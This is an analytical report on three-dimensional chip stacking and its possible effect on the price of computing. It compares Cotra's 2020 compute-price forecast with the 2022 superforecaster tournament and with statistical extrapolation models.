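Flash repeats the same simple cell billions of times, so every layer can be identical and one straight hole through the stack can define a cell in each layer. If each layer needed its own masks, as it would in a stacked processor whose layers differ, patterning costs would rise with the number of layers and stacking would save much less.

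Heat was not a serious obstacle, because a flash chip reads or writes only a small fraction of its cells at a time and the rest need almost no power. Stacked cells are slower because their channels consist of many small silicon crystals, which conduct less well than the single crystal under a flat cell, but a storage chip can tolerate the delay.

A drive with layered chips fits the same socket and works with the same software as one with flat chips, so customers could switch as soon as the price was low enough. Several large manufacturers sold similar products, so prices fell to production cost once the shortage ended.

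Most of those manufacturers already made flat flash. According to Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between All Those Emerging Memory Technologies?*, Handy's firm, Objective Analysis, projected in 2008 that a different kind of memory would become cheaper once flash could no longer shrink. Flat flash stopped shrinking at 15 nanometres, earlier than the projection assumed, but by then its manufacturers had started to stack it.

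## Processors built in layers

Building in layers kept the price of flash memory falling, and chipmakers hope it can do the same for processors. A layered processor can fit more transistors into the same area and have memory directly above its arithmetic circuits. But each layer of logic needs its own manufacturing steps, and all the layers have to lose their heat through the same surface. Chip companies are now moving to two layers of logic, while processors with many layers exist only as prototypes made with very old manufacturing processes.

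### What "three-dimensional" can mean

Manufacturers make most stacked chips by finishing separate pieces of silicon and then joining them. The high-bandwidth memory beside an AI processor is made this way, and some ordinary processors carry an extra chip of cache, a small fast memory, on top. In many stacks, signals travel through metal columns called through-silicon vias. Hybrid bonding, a newer method, presses two very flat wafers together and heats them until the insulation on their surfaces joins and the copper pads on each side fuse.

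Chipmakers are also developing stacked transistors. CMOS circuits use transistors of two opposite types, which normally lie side by side. Stacking one type on top of the other could cut the area of a logic cell by about half, but designers could make that change only once. *Low Distortion Fusion Bonding using Pneumatically Warped Wafers* (2026) cites a version that Vandooren and colleagues presented in 2024.

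In monolithic 3D, a factory finishes one layer of transistors and wiring, then builds the next directly on top. The layers connect through the same tiny vias that link the levels of wiring in any chip, so the connections can be much denser than through-silicon vias. Subhasish Mitra compares about 3,000 through-silicon vias per square millimetre with 100 million monolithic connections in the same area in *N3XT 3D MOSAIC*, a talk about his Stanford group's work on layered chips.

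| Method | Distance between connections | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Through-silicon vias | about 18 µm | 3,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, some of the most advanced logic chips on sale | 10 µm | 10,000 |
| Hybrid bonding, Huawei's Kirin 2026 | 1.5 µm | 440,000 |
| Stacked transistors | within each cell | roughly 100 million |
| Monolithic 3D | 0.1 µm | 100 million |

(The figure for stacked transistors assumes one connection per pair at the density of a current leading process.)

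Fitting more transistors into a given area shortens the wires between them, which saves electricity, and puts more arithmetic into one package. It doesn't reduce the amount of silicon the factory has to process. Shorter paths to memory can lower the price of computing more, because they raise utilisation. Memory built on top of the logic might also replace the separate memory and its packaging, which account for $4,000 of the $6,400 it costs to produce a B200.

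### The cost of another layer

Unlike the layers of flash, those of a processor differ, so each one needs its own round of printing, etching and wiring.

Suppose that processing one layer costs c, joining it to the stack costs j, and packaging and testing a finished chip costs s. A stack of n layers costs nc + (n − 1)j + s, while n flat chips cost nc + ns. The saving per layer is therefore

(s − j) × (n − 1)/n

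Stacking lowers the cost per transistor only if joining a layer costs less than the packaging and testing it avoids. For example, if each layer costs $100 to make, packaging and testing a chip costs $30, and joining a layer costs $20, then stacking two layers saves about 4% compared with making two separate chips. Adding more layers can never raise the saving above 8%.

Defects can easily cancel a saving of that size. If a share y of the layers work and the manufacturer joins them without testing, only y^n of the stacks of n layers work. If the manufacturer tests every layer and joins only the good ones, a stack fails only when a join fails. The table uses assumed success rates of 98% for joins in the tested stacks and 100% for joins in the others.

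| Layers | Untested, 90% of layers work | Untested, 60% work | Tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% | 98% |
| 4 | 66% | 13% | 94% |
| 8 | 43% | 1.7% | 87% |

The 60% column is realistic for large AI chips, since Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the B200's logic dies work. At that yield, a four-layer stack made without testing uses about eight layers of silicon for every layer in a working product, compared with 1.8 when testing is used.

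These figures apply when each added layer is as large as the original chip. Splitting an existing design into two half-size layers is less risky. If 60% of the flat chips work and defects fall at random, about 77% of the half-size layers work, so about 60% of untested stacked pairs would work too, before counting failed joins. Testing the layers before joining them would raise the usable share of the silicon to about 77%, again before counting failed joins.

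Testing chips before stacking them is hard to combine with very dense connections. A machine can pick out good chips and place them one at a time, but only with accuracy at the micrometre level, according to Tingbo He (2026) in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*. Joining whole wafers allows finer connections, but each chip is then joined to the one opposite it, whether or not that chip works. In monolithic 3D, a defect in an upper layer can ruin the good layers below it. Spare circuits help with all of these problems, especially in memory and in processors with many identical cores.

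### Getting the heat out

Every active layer of logic adds heat, but the surface that cools the chip stays the same size. Nvidia's H100 gives off about 85 watts per square centimetre at full power. Two such layers would send 170 watts through each square centimetre, and four would send 340.

Heat from the layers farthest from the cooler also has to cross all the others. In a stack of n equal layers, the boundary next to the cooler carries the heat of n layers, the next boundary carries the heat of n − 1, and so on. If the heat of one layer causes a temperature difference of ΔT across one boundary, the farthest layer is hotter than the cooler by

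ΔT × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = ΔT × n(n + 1)/2

If ΔT is 3 °C, the difference is 9 °C for two layers, 30 °C for four and 108 °C for eight. A stronger cooler does little to reduce this difference. In Mitra's example of four layers of AI accelerators under an advanced heat sink, 88% of the temperature rise occurs inside the stack.

Metal columns can carry heat through the stack, but Mitra estimates that they add 5% to the area of a chip with three accelerator layers and 78% to the area of one with twelve. His group is trying to replace some of the insulation between layers with a film of diamond, which conducts heat about 500 times better. In a test structure, the diamond reduced the temperature rise about tenfold.

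Designers can also avoid most of the heat problem by putting all the arithmetic in the layer next to the cooler and using the other layers only for memory, which gives off little heat. Or they can run the logic more slowly.

### Huawei's folded phone chip

American export controls prevent Huawei from using the machines that print the smallest transistors, so it has started to split its circuits between two bonded layers, and it chose to run its logic more slowly. The Kirin 2026 is its first phone processor of this kind. Citing the company's own measurements, Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, reports that the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 55% more than its single-layer predecessor, and about 50 million vertical connections, of which 10% to 15% carry signals.

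For the same work, the chip uses 66% less power than its predecessor in the AI block, 58% less in the graphics block and 41% less in the main processor core. Tingbo He attributes much of this saving to wires that are 20% shorter on typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths.

In the AI block, however, most of the power saving comes from a lower voltage. Huawei gave the block more cores and cut its clock frequency by 63%, so it could run at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut power by 58%. Shorter wires and all other changes cut the remaining power by only about a fifth. A flat AI block with the same extra cores could have run at the same lower voltage, though it would have covered much more of the chip.

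The block's power per unit area fell by 73%, more than its total power did, so its footprint grew by about a quarter. Its two layers together contain about 2.5 times as much silicon as before. Its top speed is 2.4 times as high, so performance per unit of silicon has hardly changed.

Across the whole chip, too, if both layers cover its full area, Huawei processes twice as much silicon for 1.55 times as many transistors, or 29% more silicon per transistor. This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim, reported by Wccftech, that the design will cut costs by 30%. Huawei may be comparing the design with a single layer of the same density, which would be very expensive to make on its older machines. Even if the claim holds, a 30% cut equals less than a year of progress in AI chips.

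The signal-processing block's power fell by 25%, but its footprint fell by 40%, so its power per unit area rose by 24%, which concentrates the heat. Huawei says that the version for 2027 has corrected this. At top speed, the AI, graphics and main processor blocks also give off more heat per unit area than their predecessors, and data-centre operators want to run their chips fast. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) lists other problems, including warped wafers, alignment and design software, that will need three to five more years of work.

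### Building upwards without damaging what is below

Monolithic 3D has the additional difficulty that the heat used to make one layer can damage the layers beneath it. To make a silicon transistor, a factory adds small amounts of other elements and heats the wafer to at least 1,000 °C so that they settle into the crystal. Temperatures above about 400 °C can damage finished transistors and wiring, according to *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018), so the upper layers need either a cooler way of processing silicon or another material.

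Carbon nanotubes, rolled-up sheets of carbon one or two nanometres wide, are the most developed alternative for logic. They grow at high temperatures, but engineers can grow them on a separate wafer and then transfer them. Researchers are also trying silicon processed at low temperature, thin films of metal oxides, and materials a few atoms thick. For memory, the usual choice is resistive RAM (RRAM), in which a voltage pulse changes the resistance of a thin layer of oxide. RRAM keeps its data without power, and factories can make it below 300 °C.

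Nanotube transistors are still far behind silicon. Some nanotubes behave like metal and never switch off, and others land in the wrong place. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (2024) deals with two ways the devices change over time, and it cites a factory process with gates 320 nanometres apart. Gates in leading silicon processes are about 50 nanometres apart, so a nanotube layer with 320-nanometre spacing would hold only a small fraction as many transistors.

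RRAM cells wear out as they are rewritten. Whole arrays have survived between 10^5 and 10^7 writes per cell, compared with 10^15 for ordinary memory. The Stanford group calculated that some programs could destroy the busiest cells within about ten seconds. Its remedy is to shift all the addresses by a random amount every 52 minutes, which spreads the writes evenly, and to keep the most frequently changed data in a small conventional memory. In simulation, this extended the memory's life to ten years for running finished models, but to only one year for continuous training. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) argues that stacking does not remove most of the disadvantages of such memories, so chips would still need several kinds of memory.

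### The thousandfold projection

The largest claims for monolithic 3D come from Stanford's N3XT project. *Energy-Efficient Abundant-Data Computing* (Sabry Aly, Gao and colleagues, 2015) claimed a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency on tasks with large amounts of data. The group's later simulations use the energy-delay product, which is the energy a task takes multiplied by the time it takes. A chip that is 32 times faster and uses a 32nd of the energy per task improves this product about 1,000-fold, but does only 32 times as much work in the same time.

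The group compared a flat AI accelerator, connected to ordinary memory chips, with a layered one that had the same number of arithmetic units.

| Task | Times faster | Times less energy | Energy-delay gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one input at a time | 32 | 62 | 1,971 |
| Language model, 16 inputs at a time | 18.5 | 21 | 388 |
| Image recognition, 16 inputs at a time | 5.3 | 5.7 | 30 |

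The gain is largest when the flat chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. It spent 99% of its time waiting when it processed one input at a time. Data centres process many inputs together, which shortens the wait and reduces the gain.

Part of the gain comes from assuming that nanotube transistors are three times as fast as silicon ones and use a third of the energy. If silicon transistors do the arithmetic instead, the gain on image recognition falls from 30 to 9. The language model's gain depends even more on the transistors in the upper layers. It would fall from 1,971 to 202 if they were only as good as silicon ones, and to 2 if they were ten times slower and used ten times as much energy.

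The simulations also depend on how close together the vertical connections are:

| Distance between connections | Energy-delay gain, language model, one input | Image recognition, 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 µm | 102 | 23 |
| 0.1 µm | 1,971 | 30 |

Huawei says it has already used bonding to make test chips with connections 1 micrometre apart. If the simulations are right, bonded chips could therefore get most of the gain on work that mainly needs arithmetic, without monolithic layers.

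The flat chip in the comparison is weaker than the ones AI companies buy. Adding high-bandwidth memory, which those companies' accelerators already have, improved the flat chip's score by up to threefold. The simulated language model was also small, with 1.2 billion parameters that fitted into the chip's own 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters would need dozens of such chips. Mitra's group has linked eight small chips, each with 12 megabytes of RRAM, and together they used less than 10% more energy and time than a single hypothetical chip with enough memory for the whole model. That test used models of up to 96 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a 70-billion-parameter model.

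### The chip from SkyWater

In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania and MIT presented a monolithic chip made by SkyWater, a commercial chip manufacturer in Minnesota. It has silicon logic at the bottom, with RRAM and nanotube transistors above it. The factory built the upper layers at or below 415 °C.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports that the chip reads its memory four times as fast and does four times as much computing as a flat design of the same area with silicon transistors and RRAM. The extra layer seems to help by leaving room under the memory for more of the amplifiers that read it, so the chip can read more cells at once.

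Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) also reports a larger, twelvefold gain in simulations of chips with more layers, on AI tasks that included some based on Meta's LLaMA language model. The researchers say only that their design opens a path to improving energy-delay product by 100 to 1,000 times.

The fourfold gain is real progress, but it is relative to another chip made with the same process. SkyWater used 90- and 130-nanometre technology, which leading manufacturers introduced more than twenty years ago, so a current GPU would be far faster than either chip.

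Progress has also been slow. SkyWater began this work in 2018 under a $61 million programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. IEEE Spectrum later reported that Max Shulaker of MIT had shown a wafer with a layer of nanotube transistors and a layer of memory, which he called the first monolithic 3D chip made in a foundry. The 2025 chip adds complete memory circuits that drive digital logic, and the design files other engineers need to make their own versions.

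### What manufacturers plan

Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, due in 2028, will reportedly have at least two layers of logic. Epoch AI estimates that this would give them over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 224 million for the process behind the current Rubin generation. That is a 2.2-fold increase in two years, which matches the current growth rate of AI chips' performance per dollar. But Feynman would need two layers of silicon to achieve it, so its cost per transistor will probably fall much less.

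Huawei's first AI chip with folded logic is due in 2030. TrendForce reports that the company expects three or more active layers per package and about 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2035, while Wccftech gives 2031 for that density. Starting from the Kirin 2026, density would have to grow 6% a year to reach that level by 2035, or 11% a year to reach it by 2031.

Plans for memory include stacks of 20 layers and, in the longer term, memory directly on top of the processor. Chen and colleagues aim to increase AI efficiency 1,000-fold over ten years, which would require it to double every year. They count on dense 3D integration, along with better models and software, to reach that goal.

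### What layers could do to the price

A second layer of logic could make computing cheaper even if transistors did not get cheaper. The logic dies account for less than 15% of the cost of producing a B200, so doubling them would add less than 15%. GPUs draw about 41% of a Blackwell site's power. If each GPU's price rose by 15% and its power draw doubled, electricity and the building, including its power and cooling equipment, would cost about 41% more. That would add $0.8 billion to the site's yearly cost, and the more expensive GPUs would add $0.5 billion, raising the total from $8.5 billion to $9.8 billion. Peak arithmetic performance would double, so the cost of arithmetic would fall by a factor of about 1.7, equal to a little under a year and a half of progress at the current rate. This estimate assumes that memory keeps up and the heat can be removed. A larger package with more flat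 dies side by side could bring much the same gain.

Stacking memory above the logic has more potential. The table is based on the generous assumptions that a layered accelerator costs the same as a GPU and that the speed-ups from small experimental chips carry over to large ones.

| Speed-up | Where it comes from | Price fall if it applies to two-thirds of AI computing | Price fall if it applies to all | Years of progress if it applies to all |
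|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | SkyWater chip, measured | 2-fold | 4-fold | 3.5 |
| 12-fold | Taller version, simulated | 2.6-fold | 12-fold | 6.2 |
| 32-fold | N3XT language model, simulated | 2.8-fold | 32-fold | 8.7 |

An estimated two-thirds of AI computing goes to running finished models. The speed-up would be smaller for training, which usually keeps the arithmetic circuits busier. Even if every task got the 32-fold gain, it would fall short of the 54-fold drop that counts as a ten-year break for AI chips.

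Layered processors are digital and exact, so they could in principle do all the work of a GPU and run its existing software. Factories for bonded layers already exist, and Nvidia and Huawei both plan products. Monolithic layers would first have to move from SkyWater's old process to a leading one, with far smaller nanotube transistors and more durable memory. If that took ten years, ordinary chips would improve about 54-fold at their current rate. Some of that improvement would come from bonded layers, so the monolithic chip would have to beat ordinary chips that were already three-dimensional.

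## Cotra's forecast of 2020 and the forecasting tournament of 2022

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast listed optical, quantum, reversible and three-dimensional circuits as possible reasons why computing might keep getting cheaper once ordinary chips stop improving. Two years later, forecasters in a large tournament predicted a much slower fall in price, although at least one team had read her list. Rose Hadshar compared the two forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and concluded that the two sides disagreed about long-run prices mostly because they disagreed about how likely such technologies were to succeed.

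### Where prices enter Cotra's forecast

Cotra asked when someone would be able to afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using "biological anchors", or comparisons with brains and evolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the comparison with one human brain growing to adulthood gives about 10^28 FLOP, and the comparison with the whole evolution of animals with neurons gives about 10^41. The anchor she gave the most weight gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It assumes that a neural network as powerful as the brain is trained on tasks lasting between 15 minutes and twelve days.

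She then estimated when that much computation would become affordable, by multiplying three forecasts:

effective computation = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would cost $300 quadrillion, more than 3,000 years of the world's economic output. If computing became a million times cheaper, the same run would cost $300 billion, even without better algorithms. Cotra assumed that spending on one run could reach 1% of the output of the largest national economy, or about $200 billion for the United States in 2020. Without a very large fall in the price of computing, training runs at most of her anchors would remain unaffordable.

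### Cotra's price path

In Cotra's forecast, the price of computing halves every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after falling by six orders of magnitude. If the price kept halving at that rate, the fall would take about fifty years.

Cotra's rate is a compromise between a slow recent trend and a faster earlier one. From about 2008 to 2018, the price of computing halved only every three to four years, and she thought this slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in making silicon chips. But the earlier trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes of hardware, so she did not want to project the slower rate over half a century. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip fitted a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years.

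She could name specific sources for only the first part of the fall. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains she expected over roughly twenty years:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years, because designs change less often | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years, for the same reason | 2 |
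| Larger production runs, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

The factor of 6 seems to combine a threefold saving from keeping memory closer to the arithmetic and a twofold saving from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Every gain in the table comes from ordinary silicon. At one halving every 2.5 years, a 144-fold fall in price takes about 18 years, so these gains support the forecast until about 2038. Computing would then have to become another 7,000 times cheaper to complete the fall of six orders of magnitude.

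The list has been partly right so far. AI chips now use 8-bit and even shorter numbers. The two savings from slower progress have not happened, because AI chips are still improving quickly and Nvidia sells them for several times what they cost to make.

For the remaining gains, Cotra relied on unforeseen improvements to silicon and a switch to "an exotic form of hardware". She thought optical computing was closest, because companies were already working on it, and that three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing were further off. She was willing to bet that computing would eventually become cheaper than her list of silicon improvements allowed, possibly by several orders of magnitude. Her ordering looks doubtful in 2026, because Huawei already sells a phone processor with two layers of logic, while optical processors are still small.

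Epoch AI writes that the report ignores new paradigms such as optical computing. The model indeed has no step at which a new technology arrives and lowers the price. But its smooth price curve after 2038 makes sense only if there are gains beyond those listed.

Cotra called her hardware forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the estimates in her report. She had neither read the chip industry's own forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert about them. The price path seemed reasonable to her until about 2040, which is also about when her list runs out, and much more doubtful afterwards.

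*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that even the 2.5-year halving time was too optimistic. Its author expected the price of computing to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits, and put the chance of a lasting return to faster progress at only about 20%. One reader replied that AI developers would probably beat the general trend for some years by using specialised chips, better networking and numbers stored in fewer bits.

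The comment also objects that Cotra used a single number for the rate, which hides the uncertainty. This matters especially for sudden jumps. Suppose that computing will become 81 times cheaper by 2050 without a new technology, and that there is a 61% chance of a further hundredfold drop. Computing would then become either 81 or 8,100 times cheaper. Cotra's rate instead gives a fall of about 1,350-fold between 2024 and 2050, which is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes on a logarithmic scale.

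### The tournament's price forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They debated in writing in teams, which then summarised their arguments.

In one question, just over thirty superforecasters predicted the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Each gave a median and a range. Hadshar converted their 2024 price into FLOP per dollar and calculated the halving time implied by their 2024 and 2050 prices. The optimistic and pessimistic columns below use the group's typical 5th and 95th percentiles for the price.

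| | Cotra | Tournament, optimistic | Tournament, median | Tournament, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 2.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 7.5 years |
| Fall in price, 2024–2050 | 1,350-fold | 1,020-fold | 81-fold | 11-fold |

Cotra's central forecast is slightly faster than the superforecasters' optimistic one. The experts' forecasts for the inputs to her model tended to be closer to hers than the superforecasters' were, but too few AI specialists answered for their forecasts to be analysed separately.

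### The teams' arguments about new technology

Several teams discussed whether the price could fall suddenly. One considered a new technology the strongest argument for very low prices and named optical neural networks as a promising way to train AI models. Another copied Cotra's list of four technologies and wrote that they might keep the price halving every three to four years after 2040, when it would otherwise level off, or might return it to halving every one to two years. A third expected quantum computing to become "much cheaper much quicker". One team thought advanced AI might find ways to make computing much cheaper.

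These arguments mostly concern whether a technology might arrive. The summaries Hadshar quotes rarely explain how the technology would lower the price of a floating-point operation. Some of the examples also fit the question badly, because optical processors are better suited to running models than to training them, and quantum computers perform ordinary arithmetic far more slowly than a GPU.

Other teams gave reasons to expect slower progress, pointing out that prices had fallen more slowly since 2010, that transistors were approaching physical limits, and that the easiest improvements had probably already been made. One team argued that prices could be high if transistors reached those limits and no new technology was ready to replace silicon. Another noted that a new technology could raise prices.

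The team also argued that chipmakers might stop trying to increase FLOP/s and improve memory instead, as Apple had done with its M1 and M2 chips. The measured price of a FLOP could then stop falling while useful computing kept getting cheaper. Chipmakers have continued to raise FLOP/s, but the team was right that a measure based on arithmetic alone misses important parts of a chip's performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that compares AI hardware by memory and the links between chips as well as by arithmetic.

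Forecasters also worried about events outside the laboratory, such as a war over Taiwan that could disrupt chip production or a shortage of materials for chips. One team considered a catastrophe that would force people back to mechanical calculators or pen and paper, but decided that it should affect only the 95th percentile of its forecast. The suggestion that demand for more efficient chips might be weak looks wrong in 2026, when buyers are queuing for them.

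### One jump of seventeenfold

A 1,350-fold fall is about 17 times as large as an 81-fold fall. If the price of computing followed the tournament's median path and a new technology then cut it by a factor of 17 in one step, the price would have fallen as far by 2050 as at Cotra's rate. That drop is almost the same size as the 16-fold drop that counts as a ten-year break when prices halve every 2.5 years. At the tournament's slower rate, it would count as a break of nearly 17 years.

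The date of such a jump would matter a great deal to AI developers. They would have twenty years of much cheaper computing before 2050 if it came in 2030, but only one year if it came in 2049.

The gap could also close without any jump. A dollar buys 32% more computing each year at Cotra's rate and 18% more at the tournament's. An extra 11% or so each year, compounded over 26 years, would make up the difference.

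Hadshar attributes the short-run part of the disagreement to savings specific to machine learning, such as keeping memory closer to the arithmetic and using shorter numbers. Cotra included these savings, but the tournament asked about processors in general, so its forecasters had no reason to include them. If all of Cotra's sixfold saving from deep-learning chips came after 2024, it would reduce the gap from 17-fold to less than threefold. Some of it probably came earlier, so a new technology would have to contribute a factor of between 3 and 17 by 2050.

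Hadshar's explanation for the long-run disagreement is more convincing for the decades after 2050. If both rates continued until 2074, computing would become about a million times cheaper on Cotra's path and 4,700 times cheaper on the tournament's, a gap of more than 200-fold. Ordinary improvements in chip design seem unlikely to account for that difference.

### How the forecasts have done

Both forecasts started from prices that were too high. In her 2020 report, Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. She raised this to 3.8 × 10^18 in 2022, for three reasons:

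- The A100 offered two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100, the older chip she had used.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half.

Together, these corrections made computing almost ten times cheaper in her forecast. At the rate of progress she assumed, a fall that large would take eight years, but the only change in hardware was an ordinary new generation of GPU.

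The tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with a range from 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18. Epoch AI put the best GPU price-performance in 2023 at about 4.2 × 10^18, six times the median and well above the top of the range. At the rate the tournament forecast, closing that gap would take more than ten years, so a mistake about the current price can be as large as the sudden fall that forecasters were debating.

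Part of the mistake came from old data. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures. Many forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question, and so predicted future prices higher than those already available.

This also makes the 4.1-year halving time less reliable. If the forecasters had started from Epoch AI's figure and kept their 2050 price, the implied halving time would have been about seven years. If they had kept their rate of progress instead, their 2050 price would have been one-sixth of what they forecast. We can't tell from the published numbers which they would have chosen.

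The size of the errors depends on what the price includes. The first row below uses Nvidia's B200, a three-year working life and an assumed selling price of $35,000. The second uses the earlier estimate for a whole Blackwell data centre.

| Measure of the later price | FLOP per dollar | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Cotra's 2022 revision | Tournament median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only, at its peak rate | 6.1 × 10^18 | 15 times too low | 1.6 times too low | 9 times too low |
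| Whole data centre, 40% utilisation | 1.5 × 10^18 | 4 times too low | 2.5 times too high | 2 times too low |

(The table does not adjust for inflation, which would raise the later figures by up to a quarter.)

The tournament's forecasters predicted the retail price of a processor, so the chip-only row is the fairer test of their forecast. Cotra was forecasting the price an AI company would pay for a training run, which is closer to the second row. Her 2022 revision did best overall, but the tournament's median was about as close when all costs are included. She also had two more years of information for the revision than for her original forecast.

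It is too early to judge the long-run rates. The current rate for AI chips, 49% a year, is faster than either forecast and would cut the price more than 30,000-fold by 2050. But Coyle and Hampton's 32-bit figures for GPUs imply that the price halved only about every 3.6 years between 2015 and 2022. That is closer to the tournament's 4.1 years than to Cotra's 2.5, so which forecast looks better could depend on the number format used.

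### How much the price forecast moved the dates

Hadshar replaced the numbers for prices, spending and algorithms in Cotra's model with the superforecasters' answers. The table gives the probability that the computation needed for a transformative model is affordable by each date.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
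| Tournament, optimistic | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, pessimistic | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The median inputs moved the date by about forty years. Most of the change came from the growth of spending and, to a lesser extent, the halving time of prices. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024 and its cost to double every 8.4 years. Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years.

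The two forecasts for 2040 differ much more on spending than on price. Cotra thought that an AI project might then spend $100 billion on computation, while the tournament's rate gives about $130 million, or 760 times less. A dollar would buy 2.4 times as much computing on Cotra's original price path as on the tournament's, or 23 times as much after her 2022 revision.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of prices and spending if we ignore the model's ceilings and assume that falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms each double the available computation every 2.5 years. If only prices changed, halving every 4.1 years instead, the amount of computation that Cotra expected in 2050 would arrive about four years later. If only spending changed, to the tournament's starting amount and growth rate, it would arrive about thirteen years later. The delays are longer in the full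 model because growth slows near the ceilings.

The low spending forecasts mostly came from multiplying current costs by a modest factor. One team argued that cheaper computing and better algorithms would hold spending down after 2030. If that were right, a sudden fall in price would lead companies to spend less, and total computation would grow less than the fall in price suggests. So far, companies have greatly increased spending while prices have fallen. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train, more than the tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024.

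The superforecasters did not endorse the dates that Hadshar derived from their answers. With their median inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked them directly, defining transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year, their median answer was 3.75%. They probably disagreed with other parts of the model, especially its estimates of how much computation training would take. Those estimates span 26 orders of magnitude, from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, and a 17-fold fall in price covers little more than one.

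Later evidence suggests that the price of computing was not Cotra's main mistake either. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Her forecasts for spending and FLOP per dollar were fairly close, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030 without any new kind of hardware.

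## Extrapolation, physical limits and the chance of a jump

Cotra and the tournament's forecasters chose their rates of progress largely by judgement. Other forecasters have relied on statistics of past prices, on the history of one technology replacing another, or on physics. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about new technology, often without stating them.

### Prices as a random walk

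Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log price next year = log price this year + drift + shock

If a forecaster fits a fixed line through past prices, an unusually expensive year has no effect on the forecast for later years. In a random walk, shocks add up, so a price that ends the year 30% above the old trend will probably still be about 30% above it ten years later. The forecast therefore has to start from the latest price.

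Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. From each point in the past, they estimated the drift using the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, once they assumed that part of each shock carries over into the next year. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

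The standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the price, τ years ahead, is

K × √(A / (1 + θ²)), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift, and θ is the carry-over. A θ of 0.63 fits the data best. The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift.

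Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. For a price that halves every 2.5 years, Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit gives a K of about 0.23. The table applies the formula to such a price, with 40 years of past data.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4-fold fall | no fall to 16-fold |
| 10 | 16-fold | 2-fold to 140-fold |
| 15 | 64-fold | 4-fold to 1,000-fold |
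| 20 | 256-fold | 9-fold to 7,000-fold |

After 15 years, the top of the range is 16 times the central forecast. The model therefore gives about a 2.5% chance that computing will be at least ten years ahead of its trend by then, with no special allowance for new technology.

In the model, however, a 16-fold drop below the trend would come from a run of good years. A drop that large in a single year would be a shock of twelve standard deviations, which is practically impossible if shocks follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, although their data include several clear breaks in trend.

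Their 53 data series provide little evidence about replacements for silicon. Most are for chemicals, and only four are for computer hardware or similar products: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. A price series for transistors also can't show what happens when something else replaces the transistor.

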